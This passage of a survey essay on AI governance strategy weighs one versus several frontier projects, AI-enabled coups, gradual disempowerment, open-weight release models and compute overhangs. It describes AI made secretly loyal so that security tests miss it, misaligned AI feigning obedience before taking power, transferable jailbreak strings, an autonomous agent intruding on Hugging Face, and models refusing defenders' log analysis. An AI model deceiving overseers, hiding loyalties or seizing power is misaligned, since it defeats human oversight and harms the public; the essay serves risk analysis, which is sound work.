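The reader who made the urn argument also doubted that companies would give valuable safety methods to competitors. The reader and Davidson later agreed that the case for relying on customers to reward safer AI had weakened, because several companies had released models that blatantly lied and people used them anyway. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. If that is right, the best number is small but greater than one, and whether adding a project increases or reduces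 risk depends on how many already exist.

A single project would also be easier to stop. If its researchers found early signs that a model was scheming against them, they could investigate without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake them, and a government would have fewer people to persuade. Several evenly matched projects would have to pause together, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh study.

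Having several projects at a similar level lets people learn from mistakes, if there is time. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that with one dominant AI, humanity has a single chance to get alignment right. With many AIs of similar power, people can learn from a flawed system and build a better one, and aligned AIs can help contain the flawed one, unless attack is much easier than defense. The essay says safety researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors.

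The essay also argues that racing can either help or harm. If a single dominant AI would probably be bad, a company that can't win may still make the world safer by racing, because a smaller lead gives the winner less time to take over. If the best hope is a careful leader, the same company makes the world more dangerous by racing, because it uses up time the leader could have spent on safety. The essay adds that better defenses against takeover have a similar problem, because they stop a misaligned AI from seizing power but also stop an aligned AI from disabling misaligned rivals.

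### Coups with AI

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check in mature democracies as well as in dictatorships. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for illegal orders. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the plotters might not need to control a whole army.

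A company's chief executive could take a less visible route by replacing human researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, then ordering those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems the company sells to the military. If nobody else has AI of similar ability, every security test might fail to detect the loyalty.

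Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup is much more likely if only one project is at the frontier, because no competitor could audit its systems and the government and army would depend on a single supplier. Keeping several projects level is imperfect protection, though. A head of state might gain control of several companies' systems, and fierce rivalry could give executives an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a model's hidden loyalty.

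The danger remains even if alignment is hard. Developers might believe that a misaligned AI was obedient and use it in a coup, only for the AI to take power later. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes an AI takeover easier, because the plotter has to trust AI with the means to seize power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. Concentrated power could therefore increase the risk of AI takeover as well as the risk of dictatorship. The invented numbers above leave out this interaction.

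Keeping projects level would take deliberate effort in a fast takeoff. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the law could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. In principle, that would cut the 64-fold lead in the earlier example to tenfold. It would also spread dangerous capabilities, and open release makes this trade-off sharper.

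Another approach is to put the checks inside one project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if a large enough surge in capability follows. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government could take control of it. A group of allied governments would face the fewest obstacles, since it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. But the note argues that a project run by several democracies would have an advantage, because if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Such a project would lead in AI while political power stayed divided among its members, so the number of projects is only a rough guide to how concentrated power is. Countries left outside might still respond with theft, rushed development or military strikes,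 and the note recommends promising them large benefits and respect for their sovereignty.

### Losing control without a leader

Even if several projects stay level and no coup occurs, people could still end up powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Workers earn money and spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate citizens and give them rights.

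If AI does this work better, a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. People's wages, and with them their influence, gradually shrink, even if each decision to hand over more work is sensible and each AI does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

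Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could use the government to protect their place in the economy. They argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence the government and public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades. They add that a democracy's citizens would have less power to demand this protection once the state no longer needed their labor or taxes.

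Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and history, and don't estimate how likely the outcome is or how long it would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A serious accident or a long slowdown might give people a chance to change course.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument weakens the case for several level projects, because competition is what pushes each company and country to replace people. A single authority could in principle hold everyone back. That would end the competition, but a government with an AI workforce and army would still have little practical need for its citizens. The argument supports strong coordination more clearly than it supports a single leader.

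### Where the arguments conflict

The table shows whether each argument favors one project well ahead of the rest ("one") or a few projects of similar ability ("several"). In a fast takeoff, gradual loss of influence has less time to matter before a leader emerges. In a slow takeoff, people can learn from failed attempts at alignment if no single failure is fatal.

| Takeoff and alignment | Avoiding AI takeover | Preventing a coup | Avoiding gradual disempowerment | Main conflict |
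|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, easy | Little preference | Several | Little preference | Few reasons to want one leader, but several projects are hard to keep level |
| Fast, hard | One, if it is careful and uses its lead to slow down | Several | Little preference | The lead that gives time for safety also makes a coup easier |
| Slow, easy | Little preference | Several | One, or several under strong coordination | An authority able to restrain competition could also stop answering to citizens |
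| Slow, hard | Several if defenders can contain a bad AI, one if they can't | Several | One, or several under strong coordination | If one bad AI is enough for disaster, preventing a coup conflicts with avoiding takeover |

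## When do open weights lower risk and when do they raise it?

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to keep one project from getting far ahead, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the same model. It also gives the model to people who want to do harm, and the developer can't take it back. Whether publishing lowers risk overall depends partly on who would have obtained a similar model anyway, and partly on what attackers and defenders can do with this one before a stronger one arrives.

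### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

The offense–defense balance is how easy attack is compared with defense. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this balance can shift as both sides invest more, even if they invest equally. People often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side searches at random. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable ones. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. The attacker benefits at low effort because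 the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high effort the defender has found and fixed nearly all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also appears in their model of a ground invasion, where attackers can break through a thinly held front but not a densely held one. The pattern requires that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, which is probably not possible in missile defense. Defensive missiles would get in each other's way long before they blocked every path to a ship, so more missiles on both sides keep helping the attacker.

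Better AI tools have the same effect as extra effort by both attackers and defenders, so equal gains could help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. But programmers keep adding new flaws to software, so defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they can find flaws faster than programmers add them.

A release rarely improves both sides' abilities equally, though, and its effect depends on which side lacked a comparable model beforehand. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, if the defender already has a strong model and finds eight, while the attacker has no such model and finds two, the attacker has 0.4 zero-days on average. A release that lets the attacker find eight too quadruples this to 1.6. If instead the attacker already has a strong model and finds eight, while the defender has none and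 finds two, the attacker has 6.4 zero-days on average. A release that brings the defender up to eight cuts this by three quarters, to 1.6.

A bigger advantage for attackers may also not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then spend heavily on arms and still fight large wars. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. This offers little reassurance about engineered pandemics, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

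### Why openness might favor attackers

For ordinary software, openness usually favors defenders. Attackers could find many of the flaws anyway, publication attracts people who can fix them, and automatic updates deliver the fixes to most users. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI is likely to be different, and that openness will increasingly favor attackers as models grow more capable. It builds on a list of factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which includes whether each side could get the knowledge without publication, whether it could use that knowledge, and how easily defenders can develop and spread solutions.

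Flaws in AI models are hard to fix. Researchers don't understand the models well enough to trace many failures to their source, and a developer who improves an open model can't make people stop using copies of the old version. Attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards. Deleting a single line of code was enough to turn off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Open weights can help attackers get past the safeguards of closed models too. Researchers used two open models to construct strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

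Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary with the model and its uses. Much of their argument concerns flaws in the AI model itself, but people can also use a model to find and fix flaws in other software. The evidence on that use since 2023 is more encouraging for defenders. Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos model with identifying 271 bugs for version 150 of the Firefox browser, and rated 180 of them high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources.

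Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, draw on these figures to argue that defenders' main bottleneck is now the time of people who confirm reports, review patches and ship them, rather than finding bugs. Open-source projects may get a flood of reports and no extra staff to handle them. In the zero-day formula, D has to count the flaws that defenders have fixed, not just found, so the Firefox numbers may overstate how well less well-staffed software is defended. Attackers also have a bottleneck, since turning a bug into a reliable attack is much harder than finding it. Pesoli and colleagues think defenders need open-weight models in any case, because depending on a few companies for access isn't safe.

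*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), however, cites early polling in which experts leaned toward attackers having the advantage in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one success, so defenders have to guard everything, and they can't yet fully trust AI in the systems attackers most want to hit.

Zhang also describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. On questions about troubleshooting and practical know-how in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. That level of capability is worrying on its own, but other leading open models scored about as well, so the release may have added little risk.

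A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive scrutiny for open models that would surpass the best closed ones, since nobody could get an equivalent elsewhere. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series of them, because ten releases could each add very little risk to the one before and still add a great deal in total.

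### Who withholding delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model of a lab choosing whether to release or withhold the weights of an AI system useful for both attack and defense. The model centers on who could get a substitute. If the lab withholds the weights, others may still steal them, train a copy on the system's answers, buy access through an intermediary, build something similar, or wait for a foreign lab to publish an equivalent.

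When a model's weights aren't open, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organized criminals still have many ways to get its capabilities, while defenders such as small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers often don't. Opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model mainly because it is easy to get, have almost none.

Sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S, and defenders at a rate λ_D. The wait is random and averages 1/λ, so a rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months, and a rate of 0.5 per year means two years. Rates for independent routes add up, so adversaries who could steal the model at a rate of 0.5 and build their own at a rate of 0.3 have a total rate of 0.8.

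The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release gives everyone the model at once, so it adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date, where q is how useful the model is to the group. The table gives the results after one year if the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1):

| Rates per year | Release adds to adversaries | Release adds to defenders |
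|---|---|---|
| Slow adversaries (0.2), fast defenders (1.5) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Fast adversaries (2), slow defenders (0.5) | 0.14 | 0.61 |

If adversaries are slow, they would have had only an 18 percent chance of finding a substitute within the year without the release, so the release gives them most of the model's benefit. If they are fast, the release mainly helps defenders who lacked access, because the adversaries would have had an 86 percent chance of finding a substitute anyway.

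Commey proves a general version of this. Withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate, λ_S, is greater than the defenders' rate, λ_D. Time is discounted, so earlier access counts for more. In the paper's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so withholding delays defenders slightly more than adversaries.

Defenders can't always get help from AI models, even ones they are willing to pay for. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team wanted AI help to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines. OpenAI later identified the main driver of the intrusion as one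 of its internal research models, a closed model under test with reduced safeguards. A single incident can't show how often closed models drive attacks or how often open models help defenders.

Release can still raise risk when adversaries have a faster rate than defenders. If the model is five times as useful to the fast adversaries in the table as to the slow defenders, release adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders. Suppose instead that a unit of capability does as much harm with a sophisticated adversary as it prevents with a defender. With fast adversaries and slow defenders, release then does 0.47 units more good than harm. But release also gives opportunistic attackers nearly the full value of the model, and half a unit of harm from them would outweigh that benefit.

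### When release beats control

Commey also calculates how quickly adversaries must be able to get a substitute for release to be the better policy. In the simplest version of the model, harm is proportional to capability. Withholding the weights prevents the harm sophisticated adversaries would do with them, but only until those adversaries get a substitute. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, withholding prevents 64 percent of that harm if adversaries get substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and 15 percent if the rate is 2.

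Apart from its effect on sophisticated adversaries, release helps defenders and ordinary users, but it also allows opportunistic misuse, and the weights can't be recalled. Suppose the net benefit of these other effects equals 30 percent of the harm that sophisticated adversaries could do. Release is then better than control if those adversaries would need less than about 15 months on average to find a substitute, which is a rate above about 0.82 per year. If they would need longer, control is better.

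Whether release or control is better can depend on how quickly adversaries would find a substitute, but it doesn't always. If the other effects of release are harmful on balance, control is better however fast adversaries are. If those effects are worth more than all the harm that sophisticated adversaries could do, release is better even if adversaries would never have found a substitute. The adversary speed at which the better choice changes also need not equal the defenders' rate, so release can be right even when adversaries are slower than defenders, and wrong even when they are faster.

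Between full control and full release, labs can give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives defenders a real head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at a constant rate μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate λ_S, and the public release comes τ years after defenders get access, the chance that defenders finish in time is μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

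With the baseline rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year window succeeds 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and very fast adversaries (4), it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited window would barely improve that. It is therefore hard to judge how much a promised one-year head start would help without knowing how quickly the chosen defenders can act.

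A lab can also publish a model that refuses harmful requests by default. These safeguards might deter opportunists, though the paper assumes that sophisticated users remove them easily. In the baseline, the safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13 percent less useful for defense.

Commey compares all four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and then repeats the exercise with wider ranges for the inputs. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy does best:

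| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, the share for controlled access drops to 7.7 percent and the share for minimal restrictions to 0.5 percent. Depending on the ranges chosen, controlled access comes out best either rarely or almost as often as the leading policy. The inputs are illustrative, not drawn from data, so the shares are not the probabilities that each policy is right.

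In this model, the case for controlled access depends more on how much damage unsophisticated people would do than on how fast sophisticated adversaries are. Within the main ranges, controlled access wins 2.5 percent of the time when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38 percent when it is in the highest. It wins 25 percent of the time when sophisticated adversaries are in the slowest quarter of their range and 13 percent when they are in the fastest. Debates about open weights often focus instead on whether China or organized crime would get the capability anyway.

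Nobody has measured the rates at which different groups gain effective use of open models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but we can't infer from this when a particular group can put an equivalent open model to use. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model that month and recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small hospital can download the model but can't do much with it, while a foreign intelligence agency probably can. In Commey's baseline, everyone can use a released model effectively right away, which in cases like this overstates the benefit to defenders.

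### Publishing findings as well as weights

Open weights let other people use a finished model, but the methods behind it may stay secret. Gan found that open publication slows three racing labs to the pace they would have chosen together, but this result holds only if every lab publishes its capability findings at once.

Publication removes the gain from racing because one lab's extra research moves all the labs forward together. It also corrects how each lab weighs the danger. Each lab was already taking only a third of the danger into account, and its research now has a matching third of its former effect on its own finishing date.

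In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. It would fall to 12 percent if labs stopped competing for commercial leadership but kept their findings private, so most of the benefit comes from removing the gain from racing.

Real releases fall well short of this. They usually come after a delay, and in Gan's model a six-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Labs also keep some research private. The findings they do publish also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

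Commercial incentives make the ideal even less likely. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of when firms open their models, finds that a firm with a larger quality lead over open alternatives has more reason to stay closed and may even want to slow down the open-source community. The leading labs, whose openness would do most to calm the race, therefore have the least reason to be open. A trailing lab may well publish its weights to catch up or undercut the leader, but this doesn't oblige anyone to share the next discovery, and it could make the race closer without slowing it.

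### What a few months are worth

Capabilities spread even if nobody publishes weights. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect, in which more people can reach a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. The same efficiency gains also let the biggest spenders train better models (the performance effect), so those spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first and others will get it later.

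Pilz and colleagues stress the value of the time between a leading lab gaining a capability and others gaining it. During that time, the lab can warn the government and use its strongest model to find flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Publishing the weights ends this period at once. But a stronger model is not always enough for defense. Even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where progress has hit a ceiling, leaders also gradually lose the advantage that defense would rely on.

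A release lag, like one project's lead over another, matters more when progress is faster. A six-month lag is a small gap if capability doubles every year, but a 64-fold gap if it doubles every month. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, labs cover the second half of the distance in about the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. If public releases lagged by three months, the public would have a model about halfway along when the leaders finished.

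Fast progress can also reverse the effect of release by leaving less time for it to pay off. Consider again the fast adversaries and slow defenders, with rates of 2 and 0.5. Suppose that a unit of capability does twice as much harm in an attack as it prevents in defense, and leave opportunists aside. The balance then depends on when the capability will matter most:

| Date that matters | Added to defenders | Added to adversaries | Net effect (adversaries count double) |
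|---|---|---|---|
| One year after release | 0.61 | 0.14 | +0.34 |
| Three months after release | 0.88 | 0.61 | −0.33 |

Most of these adversaries would find a substitute within a year even without the release, but most would still lack one after three months. Release therefore adds little risk over a year, and is helpful if that is the period that matters. It is harmful if the next three months matter more, even though adversaries find substitutes at the same speed in either case.

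Those speeds would probably change in a fast takeoff. AI that accelerates research would help adversaries build their own models sooner, which would make withholding weights less useful. Defenders could also write patches faster, but they would still have to test and install them in hospitals, power stations and other places where people are cautious about changes. At Commey's baseline rate, deployment takes 4.8 months on average. In that time, capability grows by about a third if it doubles every year, and 28-fold if it doubles every month.

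### Misuse and concentrated power

The arguments so far mostly assume that the developer is trustworthy. If the danger is that a company or government will use AI to seize power, as in the coup scenarios, then controlled access adds to the danger because it lets the developer monitor users or cut them off. Open weights can give outsiders some of the same protection as a rival project at the frontier. Seger and colleagues advise against releasing some future models, but they count wider distribution of control among the benefits of openness.

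Commey includes political capture and the compromise of a provider among the possible harms of control, but only as a single number. As that number rises from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of cases in which controlled access comes out ahead falls from about 26 to 13 percent. The effect is about as large as that of adversaries' speed, and we know the number's true value no better than we know that speed.

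The danger of misuse from an open-weight model depends mainly on what the model can do compared with the defenses in place, while its protection against a power grab depends on how far it is behind the best model. If progress is slow, a lab can wait five months while defenders prepare and still publish a model close to the frontier, which keeps much of the benefit of openness with less of the danger. In a fast takeoff, no release date protects well against both misuse and a power grab. If capability doubles every month, waiting five months leaves the public with a model about 30 times less capable than the leader's. Publishing immediately would keep the public level with the leader, but would also give attackers the model before defenders had prepared.

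Even openly releasing a current model may not distribute much power, because a leading lab has far more chips and can run many more copies of the same model. Pilz and colleagues add that early leaders can entrench themselves by building AI into products that customers find hard to leave. Open weights probably do more to keep the public from depending on a single supplier than to help it resist one.

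Whether open weights lower risk also depends on the type of misuse. In cybersecurity, defenders can patch flaws and often need good models to do so, which favors openness unless fixes take too long. In biology, there may be no fix, and one successful attack could kill millions of people, so only a very large reduction in the risk of a power grab would justify release. A general-purpose model has both cyber and biological abilities. A developer can try to train out the dangerous biological abilities before publishing the weights, but Seger and colleagues warn that users may be able to restore them with further training.

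Open weights are also riskier if alignment is hard, because a model might have harmful goals of its own. People could then cause a disaster by running it with good intentions, and the developer couldn't shut down the copies. Open weights let outside researchers look for such problems, which could help a lot with models too weak to do much damage. If a model could escape human control, it would be better to check for them before publishing the weights.

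Some proposals would share models without giving them to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release based on how safe a model has proved to be, and Seger and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers and auditors special access. Such arrangements keep models away from most opportunists. They protect less well against an abusive developer, who can usually withdraw access. Giving the weights to several independent institutions would remove that power, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal them.

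## Does abundant compute make AI development safer or more dangerous?

Open weights, like any advance in AI, are of little use to someone without the chips to run them. A new system that needs every chip its developer can afford will have limited effects at first, but one that runs easily on existing data centers could have thousands of copies within days. Abundant compute can therefore make a takeoff more abrupt. But developers can also use it for safety research, or to build a lead large enough that they can take the time to be careful.

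### Hardware that waits for software

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common forecast of the time that chips would soon exceed the power of the human brain, software would follow within about two decades, and human-level AI would exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), questions whether software would follow that quickly. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Progress might depend on rare insights that have to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

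What happens after the first human-level AI appears depends on how much spare hardware exists at that point. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the AI as soon as they can barely afford the hardware to run it. They won't be able to run many extra copies, and subsequent growth can be no faster than hardware growth. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing software idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version.

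For example, suppose human-level AI would take all of a project's hardware today, but researchers don't discover how to build it for another five years. If the hardware the project can afford doubles every two and a half years, it could run four copies by then. If it doubles every six months, as compute does in Gan's model, the project could run about a thousand.

Shulman and Sandberg conclude that takeoff would probably be gentle if it came early and sharp if it came late. More hardware makes a software-limited takeoff more dangerous, because society has little time to react and the first developer gains a large advantage. If hardware is the limit, having more of it mainly makes takeoff happen sooner. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as a precaution against a late breakthrough, but doubts that anyone would want to do it.

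The contrast is weaker for today's AI, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from a group that studies how AI may develop, estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and could run on about eight. If so, the training hardware could run more than a thousand copies. The ratio grows with model size, since a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. Even a developer with barely enough compute to train a human-level AI could therefore run many copies of it, so an early takeoff might not be very gentle.

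### The argument for moving early

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing hardware that new AI software could use immediately. Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would create an overhang, because chips would keep improving during the pause and labs could train much larger models as soon as it ended.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short wait for AGI and a slow takeoff, partly because a short wait would leave less of a compute overhang. Hadshar and Lintz reconstruct the full argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully accepts it.

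They assume that a slow takeoff is safer, because society has time to respond and each generation of AI can help align the next, and argue that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. When they wrote, the leading labs were few, all Western and mostly concerned about safety, so coordination might be easier than it would be later, and there might be less spare hardware than in the future. They also argue that time is more useful during takeoff than before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to dangers they can see. It could then make sense to reach AGI sooner if that makes takeoff longer.

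One reader of the post imagines two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology makes a fast takeoff possible and alignment is hard, so acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance of survival from about 5 percent to 50. With those numbers, acceleration is the better bet unless the first world is at least 98 percent likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration could improve survival tenfold.

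*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that keeping the world's chips busy doesn't prevent a sudden jump. An AI that needs a large fraction of the world's compute might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter AIs that think much faster than people. A modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI may have a lot of room to become more efficient. If so, chips already in use are part of the overhang too, because their owners can switch them to new software.

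The page also points out that Altman, after citing overhang as a reason to move quickly, rushed to build far more computing hardware. This undermines the overhang argument as a defense of OpenAI's strategy, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Training bigger models on existing chips might use up an overhang, but building more chips gives the next software breakthrough more hardware to run on.

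*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* raises a different problem: using up one overhang can enlarge another. In the model, AI's capability depends on how much labs spend on training, how much compute a dollar buys and how well software uses that compute. Takeoff starts when the three together reach a fixed level. If higher spending accounts for more of that level, software is less advanced when takeoff starts, and more software improvements remain to be found. Bigger training runs also leave the lab with more chips to run automated researchers, which can find those improvements quickly.

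When labs ramp up spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum takeoff speed rises from 24 to 52 on the model's scale. Most of the increase comes from the extra automated researchers. If takeoff is far enough away that spending would reach its ceiling anyway, spending more now doesn't change takeoff speed. A pause in software research also makes takeoff faster, so the model supports Altman's worry about overhangs but not the idea of using up an overhang by spending more.

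The numbers are only illustrative, and the post warns that it may be wrong in important ways. One reader objects that the gap between current and maximum spending is fixed in the model, although it grows as the world makes more AI chips. Spending quickly now could therefore do more good than the model implies.

### What a pause would do to takeoff

According to AI Impacts, a cap on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or labs find a way around it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been. If progress resumes at its old rate, a one-year pause delays later advances by a year without making them more abrupt. Labs would probably catch up only partly, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and a lab that isn't making progress may lose revenue, investment and staff.

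We can use Gan's takeoff model to estimate how much a pause could compress takeoff if chips kept improving as usual. Compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and a lab normally puts half its compute into capability research. The table applies these assumptions to a lab that pauses at the start of takeoff:

| Length of pause | Takeoff if the lab returns to its usual research share | Delay in finishing takeoff | Research share that would keep takeoff at 18 months |
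|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | None | 50% |
| One year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 12.5% |
| Two years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 3.1% |

The second column shows the overhang. After a one-year pause, takeoff is almost seven months shorter, so it finishes only five months later than it would have without the pause. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* emphasizes the last column. A lab that starts a year late can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

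Compute growth during a pause makes development more abrupt if labs race afterward, but allows more safety research if they keep to the original pace. A lab with competitors is unlikely to keep to that pace by choice, so the safer outcome probably requires a rule that binds every lab.

Even without such a rule, the overhang has to be quite large to outweigh the time the pause adds. A one-year pause adds 12 months at the start of takeoff and removes 6.8 months from later in takeoff. It therefore leaves researchers with less useful time only if each later month is worth more than about 1.8 months at the start. The threshold rises to about 2.1 for a two-year pause, which adds twice as much time but removes less than twice as much.

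Nobody has measured how much more valuable the later months are. One of Hadshar and Lintz's readers guesses that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later, which gives a similar threshold of 2. Another thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If so, an early pause could easily do harm. A pause at the start of takeoff is more likely to help, because researchers would spend it using an AI that can already automate much of their work.

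The table also leaves out any effect of a pause on the supply of chips. AI labs are major customers for advanced chips, so a pause would probably reduce investment in better ones and so shrink the overhang. The reduction might be small if the pause covered only the largest training runs, since people would still buy chips to run existing models. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms on smaller models, which would add to the jump when the pause ended.

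### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, other technologies should have had them too. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress. An overhang would appear as steady growth, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had kept improving.

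The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, but jet engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

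The bandwidth of optical cables fits the pattern better, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, when most earlier generations had needed only one. The prohibition of alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 is a closer match in cause, since it was imposed by law, but there are no good data on production costs before and after. People drank less afterward than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Another possible case, from a discussion of the LessWrong version of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, is the US navy between the world wars, though the navies of the other great powers didn't follow the same pattern.

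AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it the next year. A ban also drives away investors and students, and students are slower to return. Supporters of nuclear power expect looser rules to cut construction costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but not to the far lower level costs would have reached if the 1960s trend had continued.

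This is good evidence that large overhangs are rare, but weaker evidence about what would follow a pause in AI. Most of the graphs include no pause with an outside cause, so they aren't evidence of what happens after one. The land speed record does include such a pause, and a burst of catch-up growth followed. But few people could put much money or effort into record-breaking cars, so that case may also be weak evidence about AI. The search casts more doubt on whether a government would impose a pause and then lift it completely than on whether labs would speed up if that happened.

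### When cheaper compute makes developers more careful

More compute also affects how developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing developers who buy compute at a given price. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. Each developer's performance p and safety s depend on the compute it spends on them, X_p and X_s:

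p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

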